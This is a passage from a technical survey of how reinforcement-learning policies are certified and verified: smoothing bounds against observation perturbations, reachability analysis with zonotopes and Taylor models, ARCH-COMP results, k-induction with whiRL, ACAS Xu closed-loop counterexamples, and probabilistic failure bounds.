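The radius formula extends to the third-best action, the fourth-best and so on, so for any ε it gives a list of every action the adversary could induce in a given state. Wu and colleagues use these lists to build a search tree in a deterministic simulator. The search tries every action on the list, makes a new list in each resulting state, and continues for a fixed number of steps. The lowest return on any branch is a lower bound on the smoothed policy's return at that ε. The search then raises ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible and extends the tree.

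The search produced the kind of certified return that Zhang and colleagues had thought unattainable for most tasks, but the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the adversary has two options at each of 20 steps, there are about a million branches. In Pong, the search could certify a non-zero return only when the adversary's budget was small.

Another approach treats the noise over the whole run as one long random vector. The agent adds fresh noise to each observation and acts on it once, which makes the policy random but cheap to run. Perturbations of size ε at each of H steps have a combined size of at most ε√H. Wu and colleagues show that the p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least the p′-th percentile without an attack, where

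p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and 100 steps, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the clean returns. With 400 steps, it is at least the 2nd percentile. Over longer runs, this percentile soon becomes too low to estimate from any practical number of trials.

They also derive a bound on the average return, but in the 100-step case it subtracts 80% of the range of possible returns. The percentile bound is much tighter. Their attacks never pushed a policy below any of the bounds, as the theory requires. Some agents with the same score under attack had very different certified returns, which attacks alone would not have revealed.

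### Adversaries that adapt

The percentile proof of Wu and colleagues assumes that the perturbations are fixed before the run, so the noisy observations follow a Gaussian distribution whose centre has moved by a known distance. But an actual attacker can choose each perturbation after seeing the effects of earlier noise. For example, the attacker can perturb the second observation differently depending on whether the noise at the first step sent the robot left or right. The second perturbation then depends on the first noise value, so the sequence of noisy observations no longer follows a shifted Gaussian and the proof doesn't apply.

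Kumar, Levine and Feizi repaired the argument in 2021 with a method called policy smoothing. The ordinary proof relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. An event such as "the return is at least 150" has some probability P under the original noise. Among events with the same P, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) loses the most probability when the centre of the noise moves by τ.

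Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, outline how the adaptive version of the lemma extends this. Kumar and colleagues first show that an adversary that makes random choices can be reduced to a deterministic one. They then transform any deterministic adversary into one that spends its whole budget on a single coordinate of the first observation. Such an adversary has no earlier noise to react to, so the ordinary calculation is valid again. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, state the resulting bound as

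P under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − τ/σ)

where τ limits the combined ℓ2 size of all perturbations in the run. If an agent reaches a return of 150 with probability 0.9, it still does so with probability at least 0.61 when τ equals σ, and at least 0.24 when τ is twice σ.

The first-observation adversary is the worst case over all possible environments. In Pong, changing only the first screen may do no harm, which is one reason the bound can be far below the return under any attack.

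A budget of ε at each of H steps amounts to τ = ε√H, which gives the same formula as the percentile bound. That bound therefore also holds against adaptive adversaries. The tree search already covered them, since it allows for every action they could induce in each state.

### Certified returns

The methods guarantee different things:

| Method | Policy that gets the guarantee | Budget | What is guaranteed |
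|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The trained network | Each step | Unchanged actions in the tested episodes |
| Everett and colleagues | The network with a new rule for choosing actions | Each step | The network's value estimate for one decision |
| CAROL | The trained network | Each step | Average return over a fixed horizon, with high probability, given an accurate model |
| CROP, tree search | The network averaged over noise | Each step | Return over a fixed horizon in a deterministic environment, at a confidence level |
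| Policy smoothing | The network with fresh noise at each step | Whole run | Average return over a fixed horizon, at a confidence level |

Certified returns from policy smoothing fall quickly towards zero as the perturbation budget grows. Even at small budgets, they are well below what the same agent earns without noise. The usual remedy is to add noise during training too. Wang and colleagues developed CAMP to improve on this. It penalises the network when its two best action values are too close together under noise. On its own, this penalty made the network overestimate its values, so CAMP trains one network in the usual way and a second that imitates the first one's choices while widening the gap between its two best action values.

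The experiments used 10,000 noisy games to certify each agent. The largest gain came in a version of Cart-Pole where the agent observes the last five readings and the highest possible return is 200. With σ at 0.4, CAMP's certified return was twice that of ordinary noise training for total budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. Gains in the Atari games were smaller. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, they were clearest for total budgets of 0.04 to 0.25 in one-round Pong, 0.15 to 0.4 in Freeway and up to 0.3 in BankHeist.

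When Wang and colleagues trained and tested agents without noise, CAMP averaged 195.8 in the five-reading Cart-Pole task and the usual method averaged 199.5. In one-round Pong, where a win counts as 1, CAMP scored 0.91 and the usual method 0.90. Both scored 4.00 in a hard version of Freeway. The certified policies have to act on noisy observations, so these are not their clean scores.

The Atari budgets are also smaller than they look. Changing every pixel of one 84-by-84 screen by 1/255 has an ℓ2 size of 0.33, more than the 0.25 allowed for an entire game of Pong. Neither guarantee for Pong implies the other, because Zhang and colleagues allow that change on every screen but forbid changing a single pixel by 0.25, which the total budget permits.

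An average return can hide rare disasters, so Li and colleagues certify a measure that penalises variation:

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)], with β below zero

Here X is the return and E is the average. With β at −0.6, a policy that always earns 1 scores 1, while a policy that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability scores only 0.72, even though its average return is also 1.

To bound this measure, Li and colleagues consider every distribution of trajectories within a certain statistical distance of the unattacked one. This set includes every distribution the adversary can cause, along with others, so the lowest score in it is a valid lower bound. They find that score by optimising over two variables, using averages estimated from sampled runs at 99% confidence. Kumar and colleagues derived an adversary that perturbs only the first observation as the worst case for their own bound. Li and colleagues instead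 assume such an adversary, so their result as stated covers only that attack.

The experiments covered Cart-Pole, a simulated lunar landing and a machine maintenance problem. Training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bound, even when the bound was on the plain average return, and it helped most with large budgets. In the lunar landing task, the bounds improved as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8.

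The maintenance problem suggests why. The agent observes how worn a machine is and can repair it at a cost of 2 or risk a breakdown that costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. A badly worn machine is then further above the threshold, so a somewhat wrong reading is less likely to change the decision. If the threshold is too low, the agent pays for unnecessary repairs.

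## Proving a property over many steps

To prove a property of whole trajectories, a verifier needs the network's weights and a model of how the environment changes between decisions. It can then follow every possible trajectory at once.

The usual way to do this is reachability analysis. It starts from a set of possible states and repeats three operations:

1. Compute a set that contains every action the network can choose from the current set of states.
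2. Apply the dynamics to the states and actions, which gives a set that contains every possible next state.
3. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe states.

If the reachable sets contain no unsafe states up to the last step, no trajectory from the starting set reaches an unsafe state in those steps. If a set does contain unsafe states, the system may actually be able to reach them, or the over-approximation may have added them. When the policy has to reach a goal, the verifier instead checks that the whole set lies inside the goal region at some step.

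### How the error grows

Suppose a policy moves a cart along a line, starting somewhere between −1 and 1. At position x, the policy takes the action u = −0.5x and the next position is x′ = x + u, so every step halves the cart's distance from zero.

A verifier that passes only ranges between the network and the dynamics instead computes a range for x that grows. At the first step, x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, so the verifier computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for their sum. The upper end combines x = 1 with u = 0.5, although this policy always chooses −0.5 at x = 1. Each further step multiplies the computed range by 1.5 again.

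| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True range | ±1 | ±0.5 | ±0.25 | ±0.125 | ±0.063 | ±0.031 |
| Range with x and u treated as independent | ±1 | ±1.5 | ±2.25 | ±3.38 | ±5.06 | ±7.59 |

After five steps, the computed range is 243 times too wide. A wall at a distance of 2 would trigger a false alarm at the second step, even though the cart never moves away from zero.

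Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces tightens the bound, but the number of pieces needed grows quickly with the number of steps. To reach a bound of ±0.1 at step five, the verifier has to cut the starting range into 110 equal pieces and follow each one separately. For the same bound at step ten, it needs 583. A system with four such coordinates would need 110⁴ boxes for five steps, or about 146 million.

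Boxes also lose precision when a set rotates, which is known as wrapping error. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square. After eight such turns the real set is back where it started, but a verifier that draws a new upright box after each turn ends up with one 16 times too wide.

### Sets that keep track of their origin

Better methods preserve the link between the state and the action. A zonotope represents every quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared terms e₁, e₂ and so on, each of which lies between −1 and 1. In the cart example, x = e₁ and u = −0.5e₁, so x′ = 0.5e₁. This result is exact, as it is for rotation.

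This precision can also extend a proof to unlimited time. The cart's exact range after one step lies inside its starting range, so the cart can never leave the starting range. This argument cannot be used with independent ranges, because the computed set only grows.

An unstable ReLU makes a zonotope less precise. For example, the policy u = −ReLU(x) moves positive positions x to 0 and leaves negative ones unchanged. If x lies between −1 and 1, the true next position lies between −1 and 0. Treating x and u as independent ranges gives −2 to 1. A zonotope writes x as e₁, encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines, and represents it as 0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₂, where the new term 0.25e₂ covers the error. The next position is then 0.5e₁ − 0.25 − 0.25e₂, which lies between −1 and 0.5. Every unstable ReLU adds another error term at every step.

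Star sets avoid this error by splitting. A star set contains all points Vα + c for which α satisfies a list of linear constraints. In the example, the positive half of the range becomes the single point 0 and the negative half stays unchanged, so the two pieces together give the exact result. According to Bak and Tran, star sets can compute the exact reachable set for a ReLU network and linear dynamics, but a large starting set requires a lot of computation.

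Taylor models, which are designed for nonlinear dynamics, express each state variable as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval for the remaining error. For instance, sin x equals x − x³/6 to within 0.0001 for every x between −0.4 and 0.4. The polynomial records how the variable depends on the starting state, so only the small remaining error is treated as an independent range.

Current tools combine these representations. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, which both use Taylor models for the dynamics. For the network, CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds and JuliaReach uses zonotopes. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, in which the shared terms may also be multiplied together.

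Verisig takes the opposite approach and represents the network as if it were a physical system. It applies to networks with sigmoid neurons, which output σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The function g(t) = σ(tz) starts at ½ when t = 0 and follows the differential equation dg/dt = z g(1 − g), so solving that equation up to t = 1 gives the neuron's output, σ(z). The network and the plant (the system it controls) then form a single hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden switches. Flow\*, an existing tool for hybrid systems, can analyse it.

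### Branching over the network and the dynamics together

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extended branch and bound from a single network to the whole feedback loop. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, unrolls the system into a chain that alternates copies of the network with copies of the dynamics. It encloses each curved function in the dynamics between two linear functions, much as CROWN does with a ReLU. CLIPPER can then carry linear bounds from the last state back to the first while keeping track of how the two are related.

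The linear functions only have to be valid over the states that can occur, so CLIPPER first makes a quick pass that computes a box containing the possible states at each step. The error in these boxes grows as described above, but they are often enough to settle the property. CLIPPER makes the tighter calculation only at steps where the boxes don't settle it.

When the bounds are still inconclusive, CLIPPER can split the starting state, a neuron's input, or the state at some intermediate step. For example, it might analyze trajectories where a car is left of a line at step 15 separately from those where it is right of the line. Splitting on intermediate states isn't possible when verifying a single decision, because there are none. In two tests with 96 pieces each, allowing intermediate splits shrank the final set's volume by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 compared with splitting only the starting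 state, but took 15% to 25% longer.

Akinwande and colleagues used 12 tasks from the 2025 edition of a yearly competition, converted to discrete time steps:

| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | Steps | CLIPPER's result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | Certified | 0.5 |
| TORA 1 (cart on a spring with a rotating weight) | 4 | 3 × 100 | 20 | Certified | 0.7 |
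| TORA 2 | 4 | 3 × 20 | 10 | Specification fails | 0.3 |
| TORA 3 | 4 | 3 × 20 | 10 | Specification fails | 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | Certified | 79.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 | 20 | Specification fails | 0.2 |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100, 20 | 20 | Specification fails | 14.6 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | Certified | 3.5 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | Inconclusive | – |
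| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | Inconclusive | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | Certified | 865.1 |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | Certified | 105.5 |

They count ten tasks as solved by CLIPPER, but in four of these the specification is false, as sampled trajectories had already shown, and CLIPPER only computed the reachable set. CLIPPER certified six of the eight specifications that hold. By the same count, CORA solved eight tasks, and no other tool solved more than seven. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and both navigation tasks, and its final sets were the smallest on six tasks, against two for CLIPPER. Wrapping error probably explains CLIPPER's larger sets, because CLIPPER reports every set as an axis-aligned box.

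The TORA 1 result does not fit the published description. With the stated time step of one second, the cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂ follow x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ and x₂′ = x₂ − x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃, and the policy affects them only through the last term. From position 0.65 and velocity −0.65, the next three positions are 0, about −1.3 and about −2.7, and the last of these is outside the required range of −2 to 2. Four other tools also certified the task, so the experiments may all have used a shorter time step than the paper states.

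CLIPPER never split a neuron in these tasks. The networks are small, and most of the error came from the dynamics. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, but the first pass found only seven unstable ones. The experiments therefore support branching over states, but the benefit of also branching over neurons is still untested.

A harder test used a car that brakes for an obstacle with the help of a convolutional network. Earlier work had divided the combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER's designers settled 1,116 of these. For 1,105, they could ignore the network and simply calculate the stopping distance under the weakest possible braking, while only CLIPPER's bounds settled the other 11.

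### The yearly competition

ARCH-COMP, the source of those tasks, has a category for physical systems controlled by neural networks. Its versions run in continuous time. In most of them the controller updates its action at fixed intervals and the plant keeps moving in between. Four tools took part in 2026, and the results tables list these verdicts:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
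| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The tools attempted different problems, so the counts can't be used to rank them. Up to eight entries per tool are variants of one aircraft task. For immrax, the table marks attitude control as refuted, but the report's text describes it as verified.

The size of the starting set strongly affects whether a tool can prove a property and how long the proof takes. The quadrotor must climb to a given altitude from any position and velocity within 0.4 of zero in six coordinates. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach first cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set 100 times narrower in each coordinate.

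Cart-Pole was even harder because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the specification covers ten seconds, or 500 decisions. Only CORA proved the specification, after shrinking each side of the starting set to 40% of its length.

No tool has solved the spacecraft docking problem, in which the permitted speed falls as the spacecraft gets closer to its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of this limit. The specification also leaves almost no room for error, since in the tightest corner of the starting set the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 when the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting velocities.

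The report names reinforcement learning as the training method for only two of its 12 benchmarks, docking and navigation. Several other networks learned to imitate a conventional controller. The navigation results suggest that the training method can greatly affect how long verification takes. CORA took 412 seconds on a robot controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds on one of the same size trained on sets of states instead of single points.

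The verdicts have hardly changed since 2025. The main progress was in speed. JuliaReach's proof for a double pendulum now takes 14 minutes instead of 40. All the networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

### Chaining copies of the network

A verifier for single decisions can also handle several steps if its input contains several copies of the network. The inputs of each copy must be consistent with the previous copy's action. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presents whiRL 2.0, which is built on this idea and uses the Marabou solver.

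In bounded model checking, the first copy starts from an initial state, and the solver searches for a chain of k steps that breaks the property. Such a chain is a real violation within the model. If there is none, a longer chain might still break the property.

whiRL 2.0 proves properties for runs of any length using k-induction, which checks chains of states that can start in any state, not just an initial one. To prove that a good event keeps happening, the solver looks for a chain of k states without it. If none exists, the event must happen at least once in every k steps. For a safety property, the solver looks for a chain of k steps that ends in a bad state. If none exists, a violation could only occur near the start of a run, which bounded model checking covers.

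A chain found by k-induction may start in a state the system can never reach, so it does not by itself disprove the property. whiRL 2.0 then increases k and alternates between the two searches until one succeeds or time runs out.

Aurora is a policy that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. Its network has 30 inputs, which describe delays and losses after the last ten decisions, and one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs. Amir, Schapira and Katz proved two properties of it:

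- If conditions stay excellent, Aurora keeps raising its sending rate again and again. The proof needed k = 2 and took a few seconds, and it implies that at least one of any two consecutive decisions is an increase.
- If conditions stay poor, Aurora keeps lowering the rate. This proof needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.

The first property holds even though earlier work had shown that Aurora can lower its rate under excellent conditions. Aurora can make a single bad decision, but not two in a row. "Poor conditions" here means only networks with small buffers, in which delays stay short but the sender transmits at least twice as fast as data arrives.

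Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streaming video, should not request high definition when downloads are slow. The formal requirement is only that high definition is not the policy's top choice. An earlier version of whiRL found no violation but could not prove that none exists. Version 2.0 completed the proof with k = 1 in about 20 minutes. The proof assumes four-second pieces of video and download times between 4 and 15 seconds, tested in steps of 0.1 seconds.

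A chain with k = 1 contains one copy of the network, so the Pensieve proof is about a single decision. The proof extends to whole runs because the forbidden choice cannot occur at any step that meets the assumptions.

### A robot that never stops turning

The Turtlebot study chained copies of the policy network together to check whether the robot could keep turning forever. Amir and colleagues had no map of the robot's surroundings, so they needed another way to relate each set of sensor readings to the next. They used the fact that each turn is 30 degrees, the same as the gap between sensors, so all but one of the readings carry over from the previous step.

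Because the policies are deterministic, a robot that returns to the same readings at the same spot will repeat its moves forever. A left turn followed by a right turn restores the original readings, so a chain of two copies is enough to find a robot that alternates forever. Twelve turns in the same direction make a full circle, so a chain of 12 copies finds a robot that spins forever. The queries exclude positions in which the robot is blocked on every side.

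Among the queries about full circles that finished, 45% found a violation for policies trained with double deep Q-learning, 31% for those trained with Reinforce and 12% for those trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that limits how much the policy changes at each update. Checking the loop properties and the three collision properties described earlier eliminated 778 of the 780 policies. The two that remained were both trained with PPO, and one needed twice as much clear space ahead as the other before it would drive forward.

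The collision checks, which caused most of the eliminations, each cover a single decision. Only the loop checks cover behavior over time, and only while the robot turns on the spot. None of the queries proves that a surviving policy reaches its target. Experiments on a real Turtlebot confirmed that policies with violations behaved badly.

Queries took much longer to run as the number of steps increased. One-step queries usually finished in seconds, two-step queries in minutes, and 12-step queries in a few hours. About 29% of the 12-step queries reached the 12-hour limit.

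### Does the work grow as 2ᵗⁿ?

Landers and Doryab state in their 2023 survey that if the worst case for a network with n nodes is 2ⁿ, t steps raise it to 2ᵗⁿ. This count is correct for a verifier that chains t copies of a ReLU network and tries every combination of active and inactive neurons. With the Turtlebot's 32 hidden neurons, the count rises from 2³² for one step to 2³⁸⁴ (about 4 × 10¹¹⁵) for 12 steps.

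The formula gives an upper limit on how long one method takes, and no proof shows that every method must take that long. Most of the combinations it counts can't occur. The unicycle's controller has one layer of 500 ReLUs but only four inputs. Each ReLU makes one flat cut through the four-dimensional input space, and 500 cuts divide that space into at most about 2.6 billion regions, each with one combination. The formula would allow 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 151 digits. Counting only the possible combinations gives a limit that still grows exponentially with the number of steps, but with a far smaller base.

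The measured times also grow much more slowly than the formula suggests. The two-step queries took minutes. Under the formula, going from one step to two would multiply the Turtlebot's verification time by 2³², turning a one-second query into one of 136 years. Amir, Schapira and Katz claim only that copying the network can cause an exponential increase, which fits these results better.

A verifier can also avoid multiplying the combinations across steps by enclosing the states in a new box after every step. It then solves t separate problems with at most 2ⁿ combinations each, or t × 2ⁿ in total. But it loses track of how the states at different steps are related, and the error can grow as it did for the cart. The survey's 2ᵗⁿ is best understood as an upper bound on the number of combinations an exact verifier would have to check.

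### The aircraft networks in a closed loop

The ACAS Xu networks had passed most of the checks that Katz and colleagues ran on single decisions. Other researchers had proved the closed loop safe in particular encounters with small sets of starting states. Bak and Tran tried to prove the loop safe for all permitted speeds and directions.

The search works backwards from unsafe states, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. This counts as a near mid-air collision. For each possible piece of advice, the equations of motion are linear, so the states one second earlier can be computed exactly. The search keeps only the states in which the network gives that advice, then goes back another second.

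Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network, so all states in a grid cell get the same advice. They could then find the advice for a whole set of states by running the network once per cell. The method works for any size or type of network, but only with few state variables, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables.

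A branch of the search ends safely when a set has no earlier states left. It ends in a counterexample if it gets back to a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, a distance at which the system is not yet active. The search has no built-in time limit, so if every branch ends safely, the proof covers encounters of any length.

The coarsest grid divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 pieces. The search usually found a counterexample in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed counterexamples with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. They describe four encounters:

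- A slow aircraft turns as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but too late.
- An aircraft is already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system steers it back in.
- An aircraft flying at 964 feet per second has a near collision while the vertical gap is closing.
- An intruder flying at only 390 feet per second causes one after 159 seconds. Just before it, the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees and the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

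The analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder flying straight. These assumptions all favoured the system, so harsh test conditions cannot explain the failures. The analysis also checked the distance only once per second, which could make it miss a near collision but not report a false one.

When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they obtained a proof after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the system was unsafe again. The proof holds only for the system with rounding, so it would cover a real aircraft only if engineers installed the rounding step in front of the networks.

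Simulation would have been very unlikely to produce these results. In level flight, 1.5 million random encounters contained 17 near collisions on average. When the vertical gap was closing, the same number of encounters contained an average of 0.07, or about one near collision in 21 million encounters. The fastest aircraft in any simulated near collision flew at 452 feet per second, far below the 964 that the backward search found.

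Designers never promised perfect safety, and a faster, hostile intruder can always force a near collision. Designers judge such systems by how much they reduce the number of near collisions over many realistic encounters. Earlier simulations with sensor errors put the probability of a near collision at about one in 10,000, so the networks could still be worth having by that measure. This only partly defends them, because in the second encounter the system created a danger that would not have existed without it.

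Bak and Tran did not test the original table of advice, so compression may not be the cause of every failure. The single-decision proofs remain valid, since they concern only whether the system commands a turn, which it did in the second encounter.

### The model behind the proof

Every method in this section needs the trained network, a set of starting states or permitted observations, and a trusted model of what can happen after each action. For physical systems, that model is usually a set of equations of motion.

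Small differences in how a system is modelled can change whether a property holds. In the single pendulum task, all the tools analysed the same network, and the angle had to stay between 0 and 1 radian from half a second onwards. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a controller that updates its torque every 0.05 seconds. immrax modelled the controller as reacting continuously and found a trajectory that breaks the requirement. The requirement also fails with the discrete time steps that CLIPPER uses.

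TORA 2 and TORA 3 show a similar reversal. All four competition tools proved them in continuous time, but both fail in CLIPPER's version, which moves the cart in straight jumps of half a second. A cart on a frictionless spring would really keep the same size of swing, but such jumps multiply it by √1.25 each time, or by about three over ten steps. The time steps therefore probably caused the failures.

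A model can include a bound on its own error. In the cart example, suppose an unknown push of up to 0.1 acts at every step, so that x′ = x + u + w with w between −0.1 and 0.1. The exact range after five steps is then ±0.225 instead of ±0.031, and it eventually settles at ±0.2. A proof with this range covers every real cart whose behaviour differs from the equations by at most 0.1 per step. Someone still has to measure the cart and justify the bound, and a larger bound makes the sets larger and the proof harder.

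The whiRL 2.0 proofs restrict which observations can follow one another, although they contain no equations of motion. The Aurora proof assumes that conditions stay excellent however fast Aurora sends. A real connection would eventually fill up, and the proof would then no longer apply. The Turtlebot check for loops assumes that every turn is exactly 30 degrees, so slipping wheels could free a robot from a loop or trap one that passed the check.

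The model can also include a person's choices. In the competition's VerticalCAS task, a network tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses among several accelerations. The system must be safe for every choice, but the tools simplified this to a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration or one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. For one starting rate of descent, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe when the pilot always picked the middle acceleration, but found a near collision when the pilot always picked the other.

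## Estimating how often and where a policy fails

A counterexample proves that a policy can fail, but not how often it will. All 752 Turtlebot policies with a collision flaw got the same verdict, whether they drove at the wall for one reading in a million or for nearly every reading in X. Several methods instead give a number, such as an upper limit on the chance of a collision within seven steps, or a map of the inputs on which the policy chooses wrongly. The numbers are easy to confuse because each is a probability over something different: motor faults, the policy's random choices, points in the input space, or whole test runs.

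### The chance of failing within k steps

Suppose a robot's motor sometimes carries out a command twice. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called MOSAIC for such faults. It needs the policy, a deterministic model of the environment, and the probability of each thing that can happen when the policy requests an action. For one starting state s, the probability Pₖ(s) of reaching a failure state within k steps follows from a recursion:

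- Pₖ(s) = 1 if s is a failure state
- P₀(s) = 0 if it is not
- Pₖ(s) = Σₛ′ P(s, s′) Pₖ₋₁(s′) in all other cases

The sum is short because each action has only a few possible outcomes. But there are infinitely many starting states, so MOSAIC groups them into boxes. It splits each box by branch and bound until the policy chooses the same action throughout each piece, then computes a new box that contains every possible next state. The recursion runs on these boxes instead of on individual states. Where a box has several pieces, MOSAIC uses the one with the highest probability of failure, and it counts a box as failed if it contains any failure state. Both rules can only raise the computed probability, so it is an upper bound on the probability of failure from every state in the starting box.

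Suppose a robot drives 0.2 metres towards a wall if it is more than 0.3 metres away, and otherwise stops. With probability 0.2, a motor fault repeats the command and the robot moves 0.4 metres. The robot starts between 0.42 and 0.58 metres from the wall. After a normal first step, it is between 0.22 and 0.38 metres away, and MOSAIC splits this range at 0.3. The robot stops in the nearer part, but in the farther part it drives again, and a fault then sends it into the wall. If the fault occurs on the first step, the robot ends up between 0.02 and 0.18 metres away and stops. A collision therefore requires a normal first step followed by a fault, so the bound on its probability is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

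That figure is exact for a robot that starts more than 0.5 metres away, but one that starts closer never hits the wall. Splitting the starting box at 0.5 gives a bound of 0 for the closer starts and 0.16 for the farther ones. MOSAIC refines its results by splitting the starting boxes with the highest bounds.

Bacci and Parker tested it on a pendulum and on Cart-Pole, with networks of three 64-neuron layers and a 0.2 chance that each action repeats. They could look seven steps ahead, which took about 50 minutes for the pendulum, with some 225,000 boxes after refinement, and about 30 minutes for Cart-Pole. Their maps of the starting states show a bound of zero in part of the pendulum's starting region and close to zero in much of Cart-Pole's. In Cart-Pole, the policy normally acts every 0.02 seconds, so the guarantee covers only 0.14 seconds.

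Only the motor faults are random in these results, and each bound holds for the worst starting state in its box.

### Policies that choose at random

Some policies draw each action from a probability distribution, and the probabilities vary from state to state within a box. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give each transition an interval of probabilities. Suppose that somewhere in a box a car brakes with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and otherwise accelerates, and that the bound on a later crash is 0.01 after braking and 0.2 after accelerating. The worst case is the lowest probability of braking, which gives 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.086. In general, the bound for a box c is

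Uₖ(c) = max Σ p(c′) Uₖ₋₁(c′)

where the maximum runs over the pieces of c and over all probabilities p that lie within their intervals and add up to 1.

Mixed-integer programming gives the range of each action's score, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The upper bound on an action's probability combines its own highest score with the lowest scores of the other actions. The published formula uses 1 minus those lowest scores, which cannot be right. If two actions both have a score of 0, each has a true probability of 0.5, but the formula gives an upper bound of 0.27. This may be a misprint, but the results below are sound only if the software uses the correct formula.

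The policies had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. For each task, the table gives the lowest and highest bound from several settings of the method:

| Task | Steps | Lowest bound | Minutes | Highest bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing, small starting region | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Keeping a ball bouncing, large starting region | 20 | 0 | 33 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 7 | 0.031 | 152 | 0.62 | 29 |
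| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 69 | 0.057 | 71 |

All the bounds for a task are upper bounds on the same probability, so the lowest is the tightest. For the ball policy, rectangles gave 0.63 when combined with a shortcut that merges a new set of states into an earlier set that contains it, and 0.006 without the shortcut. Octagons gave zero with or without it, so the policy is completely safe for 20 steps. For cruise control, the probability of a crash within seven steps is at most 3.1%, but how far below that it lies is unknown, because the method gives no matching lower bound. Most of the step counts were the largest for which the analysis finished within three hours.

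### Counting the bad inputs

Measuring how much of X violates the property does not require a model of the environment. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the number of inputs in X that violate the property, divided by the total number of inputs in X. Both numbers are finite because a computer can represent only finitely many inputs. In practice, the rate is a share of X's volume.

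The two-neuron policy from earlier should turn at every observation within 0.8 of (1, 0). One failure, at (1.8, −0.8), is enough to show that it doesn't. The observations where it fails form a thin strip at the bottom of the square, where x₂ lies between −0.8 and −0.75 and x₁ between 1.5 + x₂ and 1.8. This strip makes up 2.1% of the square.

To compute the rate exactly, Marzari and colleagues run an ordinary verifier twice on each box, once to look for a violation and once to look for an input that satisfies the property. If the box contains only one kind of input, they count the whole box as good or bad. If it contains both, they halve it and repeat the process on each half. In their small example, the bad boxes contain 8,951 of 10,201 points, or 87.7%.

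Each of those verifier runs can take exponential time, and the number of boxes can also grow exponentially. A fast exact method is unlikely because counting the violating inputs is #P-hard. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions, such as how many assignments satisfy a 3-SAT formula, and a fast method for any #P-hard problem would make every problem in #P quick to solve. The proof uses a network that encodes a 3-SAT formula so that each satisfying assignment corresponds to one violating input, which means that counting the violating inputs also counts the assignments. This works only if every input has to be exactly 0 or 1. The proof cites the original neurons of Katz and colleagues, which do not ensure this, but the version repaired by Sälzer and Lange does.

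Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) note in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that, unless P = NP, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee a count of violations even to within a constant factor. Such a count would be zero exactly when no violation exists, so it would also show whether there are any.

Random sampling, however, easily gives a rough estimate of the share of bad inputs. With 10,000 random inputs, the estimate is within about one percentage point of the true share at 95% confidence, whatever the network. But it is hard to distinguish a share of 0.0001% from zero by sampling, and a percentage alone does not show where the bad inputs are.

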